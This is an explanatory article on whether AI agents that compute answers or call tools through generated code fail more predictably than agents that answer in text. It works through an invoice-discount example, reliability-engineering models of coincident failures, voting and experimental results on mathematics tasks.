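# Does reasoning through generated code make AI agents' failures more predictable?

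## Answering in text, answering through code, and what makes a failure predictable

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and reading the results. The model produces only text, which it builds from tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, a process called sampling. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

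In direct answering, an agent's text contains the answer. In reasoning through code, the agent writes a program, and running it produces the answer or carries out the action. An ordinary program gives the same result whenever it runs on the same data, so using code moves part of the work from text generation, which involves chance, to program execution, which doesn't. Whether this makes the agent's failures predictable depends on where chance remains in the process and on what "predictable" means.

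### One invoice, five arrangements

Suppose a wholesaler takes 10% off every order of 100 euros or more. A customer orders six boxes of paper at 14.90 euros each and four ink cartridges at 12.00 euros each. The goods come to 137.40 euros, the discount is 13.74 euros, and the customer owes 123.66 euros.

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives the order and the rule and outputs "123.66" with nothing before it. The model samples every digit. If it outputs 123.96 instead, nothing in the output shows where the error arose.

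The model can also write out its reasoning first, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting: 6 × 14.90 = 89.40, 4 × 12.00 = 48.00, and so on to the total. This is still direct answering. A reader can follow the steps, but the model samples each figure, and an early error carries through to the end. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 additions in a row right (0.9 to the power of 50). In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2023) compared a model's written reasoning on 25 pairs of questions that differed only in the size of the numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs. They took this as a sign that the model's main trouble with large numbers was the arithmetic and not the plan, though the sample is small.

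In the next arrangement the model writes a program for this one order:

```
lines = [(6, 14.90), (4, 12.00)]
goods = sum(quantity * price for quantity, price in lines)
discount = 0.10 * goods if goods >= 100 else 0
print(round(goods - discount, 2))
```

An interpreter, the software that executes the program, then prints 123.66. The model sampled every character of those four lines, including the prices copied from the order and the sign `>=`, but running them adds no randomness. The interpreter will multiply correctly, and it will use a wrongly copied price just as reliably as a correct one. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers that their programs gave to questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the model had put wrong values into the variables, in 33% it had written the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had done both. They judged the remaining 5% correct after all. So the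 errors that remain when an interpreter does the arithmetic come from misreading the question or the data.

Now suppose the orders sit in a database and the wholesaler wants the whole day's invoices. The agent needs tools, which are functions that its software makes available to the model. The usual method is JSON tool calling, named after a plain-text format for labelled data. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes how it works. The model writes a structured record with the tool's name and arguments, and the software pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input before the model generates anything more. With 200 orders, the model samples again after every batch of results and has to copy figures from one call into the next.

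Programmatic tool calling replaces this with a script that fetches each order in a loop, applies the discount and stores the invoice. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a version in which the script pauses at each tool call, the developer's application supplies the result to the running code, and the model receives only the script's final output. The model samples tokens before the loop starts and after it ends. The loop itself is deterministic as long as the tools return the same data, but a price may change overnight, or a query may time out and the model may write a retry.

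The last arrangement is a fixed program. Somebody keeps the working script and runs every later order through it without a model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends something close to this, in which agents save working code as functions for future use. The model was sampled only once, when it wrote the script, so any misreading in the script remains until somebody edits it.

Real systems can mix these approaches. In Chain of Code, which the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes, an interpreter runs the code it can and a language model simulates the rest, so parts of the run still depend on sampling.

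### From word problems to tool interfaces

The idea of having an interpreter do the calculation took hold in November 2022, when both *PAL* and a paper by Chen and colleagues appeared. In their nearly identical methods, researchers show the model a few questions, each followed by a short program, and the model imitates the pattern for a new question. *PAL* leaves the final answers out of its examples because the interpreter will supply them. Both groups also made a point of using meaningful variable names, such as `loaves_baked`. When Chen and colleagues replaced these with a, b and c, accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 71.6% to 60.2%, so readable names evidently help the model as well as the human reader.

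These programs computed answers, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that agents should also act through code. In their framework, CodeAct, the agent takes every action by running Python, then sees the program's output or error message. They argued that code lets an agent combine many tool calls in one action with loops and if-statements, store intermediate results in variables, draw on thousands of existing software packages, and fix mistakes using error messages. Models have also seen far more code in training than tool calls in special formats. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, code raised success by up to 20 percentage points over JSON or text. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that scripts did at least as well as JSON calls in 11 of 14 more recent models.

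Commercial interfaces followed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published its Code Mode in September 2025, and Anthropic made a similar case that November. Both built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. By March 2026, Cloudflare had turned the feature on by default in its MCP server portals (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026). OpenAI introduced its own version with GPT-5.6, released on 9 July 2026 according to Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026), and has kept it in GPT-6. But JSON calling is still the dominant interface in deployed systems, according to Patel and colleagues.

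The vendors' argument is mostly about cost and speed. Anthropic gives an example in which code cuts a task from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The vendors say less about reliability, though Anthropic notes that models may make mistakes when they copy large documents between tool calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* comes closest to a position on predictability. It recommends scripts where the order of steps is predictable, and direct calls where the model must judge each result afresh or an action needs approval. By that advice, the wholesaler's script should calculate the invoices and a separate, direct call should send them.

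### Faults, failures and the word "random"

Suppose the model writes `goods > 100` in the wholesaler's script where the rule requires `goods >= 100`. Most orders come out right. But if a customer orders eight boxes at 12.50, the goods total exactly 100.00, and the script invoices the customer for 100.00 instead of 90.00.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a vocabulary for such cases. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, in this case the wrong invoice. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, here the discount variable, which holds 0 instead of 10. A fault is the cause of the error, here the missing equals sign. The fault was dormant through all the earlier orders and became active with this one. A program's failure region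 is the set of inputs on which it gives a wrong result, which for this program is the orders worth exactly 100.00. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system follows a specification that misdescribes what the system is for. If the wholesaler's own price list had "over 100" by mistake, a script that followed it exactly would still fail.

The missing equals sign produces a systematic failure, one that recurs whenever the same input, or the same kind of input, appears. The term comes from safety engineering. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, procedures or documentation can remove. A technical note reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* describes it as a failure that occurs with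 probability 1 when certain conditions hold.

Engineers tend to regard such systematic failures as the less predictable kind. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the notes to IEC 61508, the commission's standard for safety-related electronic systems. Hardware wears out at random times but at steady rates, so a manufacturer can estimate how many relays in ten thousand will break in a year. Systematic failures "cannot be accurately predicted" because the events that trigger them are hard to foresee, and engineers cannot estimate a failure rate for a design mistake that nobody has found.

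A language model's slips don't fit this scheme well. As Ladkin points out, the standard classifies every failure as systematic unless it is a random hardware failure. A sampling slip involves no worn-out part, but it behaves more like the broken relay. It comes and goes when someone reruns the same task under the same conditions, and its rate can be measured from past runs as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. Below, "random failure" means any failure that behaves this way, whatever the standard would call it.

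Either sort of failure can be silent, meaning that it produces a wrong result with no error message or other sign of trouble. The invoice for 100.00, for example, looks like any other. If the model had instead misspelt the name of a database field, the script would have stopped and printed an error message.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

People who call a system's failures predictable may mean any of four things. Repeatability means that the same input gives the same result. Regularity means that the failures fall on a kind of input somebody can describe. Foresight means that someone can name the failing inputs beforehand, and visibility means that a failure is evident when it happens. Failures with the wholesaler's invoices can have some of these properties without the others.

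| What goes wrong | Repeatability | Regularity | Foresight | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed program gives the discount only "over 100" | Yes | Yes: orders of exactly 100.00 | Only if someone checks the boundary | No |
| The model writes a new program for each order and sometimes puts "over 100" | No | Yes: the same orders | Only as a risk | No |
| The model answers directly at temperature 0 and slips on scattered orders | Nearly | No | No | No |
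| The model answers directly with chance involved, but rates its odds low beforehand on the orders it gets wrong | No | No | Yes, order by order | No |
| A fixed program stops with an error message when an order line has no quantity | Yes | Yes: incomplete orders | If someone thinks of blank fields | Yes |

The third row includes the word "nearly" because some variation remains at temperature 0. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions rounding differences in the calculations that run the model as one known cause.

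Their paper also points out that accuracy, the usual measure of success, cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They therefore propose a measure of outcome consistency. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. For example, two agents might each get 70% of invoices right. The first handles the same seven invoices in ten correctly on every run and the remaining three wrongly, so p is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The second has a 70% chance of success on every invoice, so its consistency is 0.4², or 0.16. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, because the formula measures whether results repeat, regardless of whether they are correct.

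Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean a form of foresight, whether an agent's expressed confidence matches its actual success. None of their twelve measures tests whether the failed tasks share a describable feature. That matters here because code seems to help most with this kind of regularity. A person can identify every order that will fail before any of them arrives, but only if they read the line `goods > 100` and know the discount rule well enough to see that the line is wrong. Nobody can read a model's internal parameters in that way.

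### What people hope and fear from code

The argument that code makes failures more predictable starts from that line. A clerk can run the program on orders of 99.99, 100.00 and 100.01 and rely on getting the same three results tomorrow if the program hasn't changed, whereas three direct answers from the model only show what it did on those three occasions. When a customer complains about a wrong invoice, someone can trace the error to its cause and correct every future invoice of that kind with one edit. Anthropic applies the same point to security and suggests that developers use code to set deterministic rules about where sensitive data may flow.

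The same steadiness can repeat a single misreading across every order it affects. Suppose the wholesaler handles 10,000 orders a month, and 40 of them are for a popular bundle priced at exactly 100.00. The script overcharges those 40 customers by 10 euros each, every month, without signaling an error. A model that answered directly and got 0.4% of orders wrong would also spoil about 40 invoices, but the errors would be scattered, some too high and some too low. A second run would often give different results, which would be an easy warning to notice, whereas rerunning the fixed program produces the same wrong invoices. Comparing several separately written programs, a method called N-version programming, can reveal the error only if the programs do not share the misreading.

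Programmatic tool calling may also remove a chance for the model to notice an error. With JSON calling, the figure 100.00 and the discount rule are both in the model's context, so it might catch the discrepancy. With a script, it may receive only a line reporting that 200 invoices are ready. The vendors present this as a saving, and it does reduce cost. The developer's application still handles every tool call and can log or check each one, but someone has to build the check.

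In many agents the program changes, although both views assume that it stays the same. Varda and Pai describe a system that creates an isolated environment for each piece of code, runs the code there, then throws it away. Such an agent may write `>=` on Monday and `>` on Tuesday. Testing Monday's code then doesn't guarantee that Tuesday's invoices will be handled correctly, and a mistake made on Tuesday may be gone by Wednesday, before anyone has traced it.

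## Theory: what a fixed program does to the pattern of failures

Reliability engineers worked out most of the mathematics for this question in the 1980s, when they wanted to know how far to trust safety software that several teams had written separately. Their framework consists of a way of choosing programs, a way of choosing inputs, and a record of which programs fail on which inputs. It suits language models well because they actually sample a program from a population of possible programs, which the engineers had to imagine programming teams doing.

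### Programs, inputs and scores

Each time a language model writes a script from a fixed prompt, such as the wholesaler's discount rule, it produces one of many possible programs, some more likely than others. Let P(π) be the probability that it produces program π, and let Q(x) be the probability that the next order is x. Let the score ω(π, x) be 1 if program π gives a wrong result on order x, and 0 if it gives a right one.

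A program's failure region is then the set of inputs that score 1, and their probabilities add up to its failure rate. For a fixed input x, the probability that a newly written program fails is called the difficulty of x, written θ(x). It is the sum of P(π) × ω(π, x) over all programs π. If the model writes `>` instead of `>=` in one script out of ten and makes no other mistakes, an order of exactly 100.00 euros has difficulty 0.1 and every other order has difficulty 0.

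*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with four possible programs and five inputs. In the table, 1 marks a failure.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | |
| Program A (probability 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0055 |
| Program B (probability 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0085 |
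| Program C (probability 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0085 |
| Program D (probability 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | mean 0.0058 |

The average failure rate over the programs and the average difficulty over the inputs are both 0.0058. But the programs differ in reliability by a factor of 17, and the inputs range in difficulty from 0 to 0.7. If somebody keeps one program and reuses it, how often it fails depends on the spread between programs, while the spread between inputs determines whether two programs fail together.

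Direct answering fits the same model. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that the score can be a probability instead of 0 or 1. For a direct answer, the score is the probability that the sampled text is wrong.

Even a fully deterministic program needs this probabilistic treatment. Littlewood and colleagues explain that nobody knows which inputs will come next, so the timing of its systematic failures in use is still a matter of chance.

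### One program for a thousand requests

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, and each has a 5% chance of failing, regardless of what happens to the others. The agent will make 50 mistakes on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, which is about 6.9. The total will be between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time.

Now suppose the agent writes one program and uses it for all 1,000 requests. With probability 0.9 the program is right on every input, and otherwise it is wrong on half of all inputs. The mean number of failures is still 50, since 0.1 × 500 = 50, but the total will be either 0 or about 500, and the standard deviation is about 150.

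The general formula shows where the extra uncertainty comes from. Let R be the failure rate of whichever program the model happens to write, and m the mean of R. Over n requests, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

n × m × (1 − m) + n × (n − 1) × Var(R).

In the example, the first term is 47.5 and the second is 22,477.5. The second term exists only because the requests share a program. It grows with the square of the number of requests, so adding more requests doesn't average it away. If failures were independent, 100,000 requests would produce a mean of 5,000 failures with a standard deviation of 69. With a single program, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 15,000.

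Before testing, the single program is therefore much harder to predict, but ten tests are enough to reverse this. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests with known correct answers. If the program passes all ten, the chance that it is bad drops from 10% to about 0.01%, and the expected number of failures in the next 1,000 requests drops from 50 to 0.05. We learn almost nothing by running the same tests on the agent with independent failures. It passes all ten about 60% of the time, and should still make about 50 mistakes in the next 1,000 requests.

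Suppose instead that the agent writes a new program for each request, with the same odds of a bad one. Every request then has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of failure, no two requests share a program, and the standard deviation is 6.9 again. All the answers come from code and every program is deterministic, yet the totals look just like those from direct answering. Many agents fall somewhere in between. One that writes a script each morning and runs it on that day's 200 orders would produce this over five days:

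| How the agent works | Mean failures in 1,000 | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Expected failures after ten passed tests at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, each with a 5% chance of failure | 50 | 6.9 | Almost 0 | 50 |
| A new program for every request | 50 | 6.9 | Almost 0 | 50 |
| A new program for every 200 requests | 50 | 67 | 0.59 | 40 |
| One program for all requests | 50 | 150 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

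Reuse, more than the code format, changes the pattern of failures. It makes the outcome less certain before testing and more certain afterwards.

Testing catches the bad program easily in this example because the program is wrong so often. By contrast, the wholesaler's script with the missing equals sign failed on only 40 orders in 10,000, so a test of ten randomly chosen orders would catch the error only about 4% of the time. The example sets the mean at 5% in every row to isolate the pattern of failures. Experiments are needed to show whether code raises or lowers the mean.

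Direct answering also reuses something, namely the model, and thousands of past answers can show how often it gets invoices wrong. The 5% figure assumes that someone has checked. A newly written script has no record of its own until people test it or use it. Someone who has never measured the model, though, may be just as unsure of its failure rate as of a new script's.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

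A failure total, like an accuracy figure, does not show whether the same request would fail again. Suppose one agent has a 5% chance of failing on every request, and another always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 5% of the traffic. Over 1,000 randomly arriving requests, both make about 50 mistakes, with a standard deviation of 6.9, but only the second will fail on the same requests in a rerun.

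Statisticians describe this difference by splitting error into bias and variance. Suppose an agent runs the same task many times and fails with probability θ. If each failure scores 1 and each success scores 0, its average score is θ and the ideal score is 0. Bias is the gap between the two, and variance measures how much individual runs scatter around the average. With squared errors, the squared bias is θ² and the variance is θ(1 − θ), which add up to θ, the failure rate. If the agent always fails, all of the error is bias. If it fails 5% of the time, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475.

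*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) defines error-incoherence as the sum of the variances over all tasks, divided by the sum of the errors. It ranges from 0, when the model never departs from its average behavior and all its errors are consistent, to 1, when all its errors are inconsistent. When each task is scored 0 or 1, error-incoherence equals 1 − (mean of θ²) / (mean of θ). The agent with a 5% chance of failure on every request has an error-incoherence of 0.95, and the agent that always fails on one kind of request has 0.

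Incoherence is the share of error that is variance, so an agent can make fewer errors overall and still become more incoherent. Rabanser and colleagues proposed a score for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4θ(1 − θ). It contains the same variance but doesn't divide it by the error. The agent with a 5% chance of failing therefore scores 0.81 out of 1 for consistency, although 95% of its error is variance.

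Statisticians traditionally retrain a model many times and use the split to study luck in training. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the sampling and, for some tasks, the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure of error for multiple-choice questions uses the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, and they also use squared errors for coding tasks. They find that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer.

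Reusing a program has a large effect on this measure. Suppose the bad programs in the earlier example all fail on the same half of the inputs. When the model writes a new program each time, those inputs have difficulty 0.1, the others have difficulty 0, and the error-incoherence is 0.9. If somebody saves one of the bad programs and reruns it, every score becomes 0 or 1 and the error-incoherence falls to 0. Saving the program turns variance into bias without changing the model or its chance of making a mistake.

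A model can also fail consistently when it writes fresh code each time. If it misreads the discount rule in 95% of its scripts, it will fail on orders of exactly 100.00 almost every time. On those orders, only 5% of its error is variance.

### What a vote can remove

Running a task several times and taking the majority answer is an easy way to reduce random failures. If each run independently has a 30% chance of failure, the majority of five runs fails about 16% of the time, and the majority of 21 runs fails less than 3% of the time. Repetition doesn't remove a systematic failure, because the failure recurs in every run.

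If the chance of failure is above one half, majority voting makes failure more likely. With a 70% chance of failure per run, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model judged whether coding agents' work met a list of criteria. The judge was usually wrong on a fifth of the criteria. On those, it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote, 4.4% with five and never with nine. But the researchers sorted the criteria by the results of the same nine runs, which guaranteed the zero, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the effect than as a measure of its size.

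Most tasks have more than one possible wrong answer, which helps the vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, with enough runs, voting settles on the answer the model gives most often. The right answer therefore needs to be more likely than any single wrong one, but it doesn't need to reach 50%. If a model gets an invoice right 40% of the time and spreads its errors over dozens of different totals, the right total will win. But if it misreads the discount rule half the time and bills 100.00 as a result, the vote will settle on 100.00.

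Arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, but programs that share a misreading of the problem all print the same wrong total. An interpreter removes the arithmetic slips, so it can reduce the number of errors while raising the proportion that voting can't correct.

High error-incoherence is a sign that repeated runs will help, but it doesn't determine exactly when they will. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging several runs divides the variance by the number of runs and leaves the bias unchanged. For a task that fails 30% of the time, the squared bias is 0.09, however many runs are averaged. A majority vote can still get such a task right almost every time, because it in effect rounds the average to the nearest answer. Voting depends on whether the right answer is the most common one.

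Direct answers can be systematic too. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to stand in for individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-represented group.

### Why separately written programs fail together

N-version programming compares the results of several separately written programs. It is appealing because, if the programs fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied. Two programs that each fail on 0.5% of inputs would then both fail on only one input in 40,000. Eckhardt and Lee proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that writing the programs separately does not justify multiplying their failure rates.

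The proof is short. For a given input x, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Their failures on that input are independent. In use, though, the input varies, so the probability that both fail is the average of θ² over the pattern of use. For any quantity that varies, the average of the square is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance:

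probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programs were written independently.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two equally likely sets of conditions. Each coin comes up tails 40% of the time in one set and 60% in the other, so half the time overall. But the chance that both come up tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

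The excess is far greater when a few inputs account for most of the failures. Suppose 99% of inputs have difficulty 0.001 and the other 1% have difficulty 0.401. The mean is 0.005, as in the multiplication above, but two programs fail together with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.401², or about 0.0016. That is 64 times the 0.000025 expected if failures were independent. If one program fails on an input, there is an 80% chance that the input is one of the hard ones, so the other program's chance of failing on it rises from 0.5% to 32%.

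For a majority vote, one similarly works out how often the majority fails on each input, then averages over the pattern of use. In this example, a majority of three programs fails on 0.0035 of inputs, modestly better than the 0.005 for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the rate would be 0.000075. Adding more programs helps, but slowly, because the difficulty of the hard inputs, 0.401, is only a little below one half. If it were 0.6, each additional pair of programs would make the majority more likely to fail on those inputs.

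Eckhardt and Lee prove that a majority vote does no worse on average than a single program if no input has a difficulty above one half. In one of their examples, seven programs worked best and adding more made the system slightly worse. In another, the average program failed on 0.0002 of inputs, and it took 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Assuming independent failures suggested that five would be enough. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice and chose the distributions of difficulty in these examples by hand.

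More recent work supports the general result. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a different mathematical model to votes from 28 language models. In that model, if errors are positively dependent, some error remains however large the committee becomes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) counted 429 cases in which two or more agent-written programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

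All these formulas describe averages, and a particular pair of programs may be much better or worse. In the miniature example from Littlewood and colleagues, an average pair fails together on 0.37% of inputs. Programs A and D never fail together, while B and C fail on exactly the same inputs. A developer with two programs can't tell from the average which kind of pair they are. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between programs rather than assume it.

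### Writing programs by different methods

The result above assumes that all the programs come from the same distribution. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one program comes from method A and another from method B, each input has two difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x), and

probability that both fail = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + Cov(θA, θB).

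The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independence predicts, and in principle they might never fail together.

To continue the earlier example, suppose each method has difficulty 0.401 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. If the two methods share no hard inputs, both programs fail on about 0.000009 of inputs, which is below the 0.000025 expected if they failed independently. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, both programs fail on 0.0008 of inputs. This is half the rate for two programs from one method, but still 32 times the rate under independence. So most of the benefit depends on the methods having almost no hard inputs in common.

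In practice, few people know which inputs are hard for which method. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They warn that a very different method may be a bad choice if its programs are much less reliable, and that mixing methods can do harm when three programs decide by majority vote. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found that voting achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would allow, and even less when one model wrote all the programs.

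For an agent, different methods could mean different models or programming languages, or checking a program's result against a direct answer. This check looks promising for arithmetic, which is hard for direct answering but trivial for an interpreter. But if the model tends to misread the discount rule, orders of exactly 100.00 are hard for both methods, and the covariance in that case is positive.

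*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same equation to a model that writes code and another that reviews it. One function gives the chance that the writer introduces a flaw, and the other gives the chance that the reviewer misses it. Ghanem argues that a shared model or shared training data raises the covariance, because a model tends not to flag the patterns it tends to write. To test this, one can plant flaws from another source. If the reviewer misses the writer's own flaws more often than the planted ones, the writer tends to introduce the kinds of flaws that the reviewer tends to miss.

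Ghanem expects deterministic code analyzers and formal proofs to avoid these blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. These tools cannot help if the specification is wrong, as with the mistaken price list.

### Where real agents depart from the model

Eckhardt and Lee's result requires the programs to be written separately. Common training doesn't violate this condition, because its effects are already part of each input's difficulty, but an agent violates it by writing a second program while the first is still in its context. Salako and Strigini show that any influence that varies and affects both programs adds a covariance term even for a single input. This term can be negative, for example if a manager tells the second team to use a different algorithm. Clarifying the specification for every team may make the programs' failures more likely to coincide, yet improve each program so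 much that the whole system becomes more reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently and in a stable pattern. This matters for a fixed program because its failure rate is the share of inputs that fall in its failure region. If a promotion raises the bundle priced at 100.00 from 0.4% of the wholesaler's orders to 5%, the faulty script's failure rate rises from 0.4% to 5% without any change to the code, and the failures cluster while the promotion lasts. The promotion would not change the failure rate of an agent that is equally likely to fail on every order. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues regard reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and test results from one environment do not carry over to another.

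The distribution of programs may also shift. If a vendor replaces the model, P(π) changes, and so does the difficulty of every input for an agent that writes fresh code. A saved script keeps the same failure region unless something it depends on changes. When somebody corrects the script, the region usually shrinks. Littlewood and colleagues in effect define a fault as the set of inputs that a correction turns from wrong to right, and a random slip has no such set of inputs to remove.

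Feedback within a task is harder to handle. An agent may read an error message and rewrite its program, or store a wrong invoice that becomes an input to the next day's accounts. For a single request x, difficulty can still be defined as the chance that the program written for x fails on x. In a long task, however, the steps are not separate draws. Littlewood and colleagues faced the same problem with aircraft control software, whose behavior depends on its own earlier calculations, and one of their solutions was to treat a whole flight as one input. Researchers can likewise treat an agent's whole task as one input and score only the outcome. But a long task rarely recurs in exactly the same form, so it is hard to observe whether a failure is repeatable.

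Feedback also limits voting. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance typically builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and that averaging over several attempts is impractical when actions can't be undone. An agent can't take a majority vote over invoices it has already emailed to a customer, but it can write five scripts, run them on a copy of the day's orders and compare the totals before sending any invoices.

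Comparing scripts exposes an error only if their outputs differ, and a score of 0 or 1 doesn't record whether two wrong scripts gave the same answer. Eckhardt and Lee deliberately count detected and undetected failures alike, because they had in mind systems such as flight control, where losing the function is dangerous whether or not the failure is detected. The difference matters for invoices, because someone will check the order if two faulty scripts print 100.00 and 93.00, but not if both print 100.00.

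## Experiments on mathematics: text against code

The theory describes what happens when somebody reuses a program, but it doesn't show which inputs are hard for a model when it writes code or when it answers in text. Mathematics problems are convenient for testing this because each has a known answer, and researchers can have the same model solve it both ways. They can also change the numbers in a problem without changing the method that solves it.

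When a model switches from text to code, it may make different kinds of mistakes, for example misreading questions instead of multiplying incorrectly. Its mistakes may also become more or less likely to recur. Most experiments measure accuracy or the kind of mistake, and only a few provide evidence on whether mistakes recur.

### What the interpreter takes over

Switching from text to code changes two things. The model writes its solution as a program, and an interpreter runs it. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these changes by adding an intermediate condition, in which the model writes a program and then works out in text what it would print. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including long arithmetic, sorting and route planning. The models got 17.2% right in text, 17.4% right by simulating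 their own programs, and 48.8% right when an interpreter ran the programs. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from execution.

When a model simulated its own program instead of running it in an interpreter, it rarely noticed a fault that the interpreter would have executed. The simulation was right and the interpreter wrong in only 1.6% of cases, while the reverse was true in 33.1%. Even the 1.6% may overstate the benefit of simulation, because the model may sometimes have ignored its program and answered from the question.

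About 70% of the failed programs ran to the end and returned a wrong answer. The rest failed visibly, with a syntax error, a crash or a timeout. Across the six models, the share of failed programs that ran to the end ranged from 56% to 82%.

Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on a smaller set. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in text and 54.0% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% in text and 77.5% with executed code, but the first figure is based on 330 answers and the second on only 138 program results, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

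The advantage can be much larger on longer computations. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. The models received the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and had to cancel out the known terms' effect to identify the next one. With 255 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 succeeded once in 100 attempts and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 never did. A random guess succeeds once in 220. When the models could write and run code, Sol succeeded in 44 of 46 completed attempts and Opus in 49 of 50.

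Koplow and colleagues then tested whether a successful program helps a model that can't run it. They left the program and its output in the context of two smaller models, disabled code execution, and asked for the next term. Accuracy was 0.4% or lower, even after three chances to revise.

Nearly every text attempt at this task failed at that depth, so the failures were already easy to predict. Code eliminated most of them, and too few remained to tell whether they would recur.

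### From arithmetic slips to faulty reasoning

In those experiments, a correct program was the whole solution. By contrast, *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) introduces PYMATH, a benchmark of 1,679 competition problems for which Python code is helpful but not sufficient. The researchers tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 selected the problems. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled themselves, both agreed with 76% of its selections.

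Mean accuracy rose from 37.8% without the interpreter to 43.3% with it, but the change varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%.

The researchers then used GPT-5 to check the models' reasoning for four kinds of error: mistakes in algebra or arithmetic, gaps in logic, unsupported assumptions, and unsuitable strategies. With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became less common, and the other three kinds became more common in nearly all the models. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that wrong programs for financial questions mostly contained wrong values or formulas.

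Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the cause "tool-induced myopia", meaning that a model with a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. One of their problems is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried some pairings by algebra, then wrote a script to check every starting number up to a limit. The script found sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model correctly concluded that there were no others, but the search could not rule out a solution above its limit.

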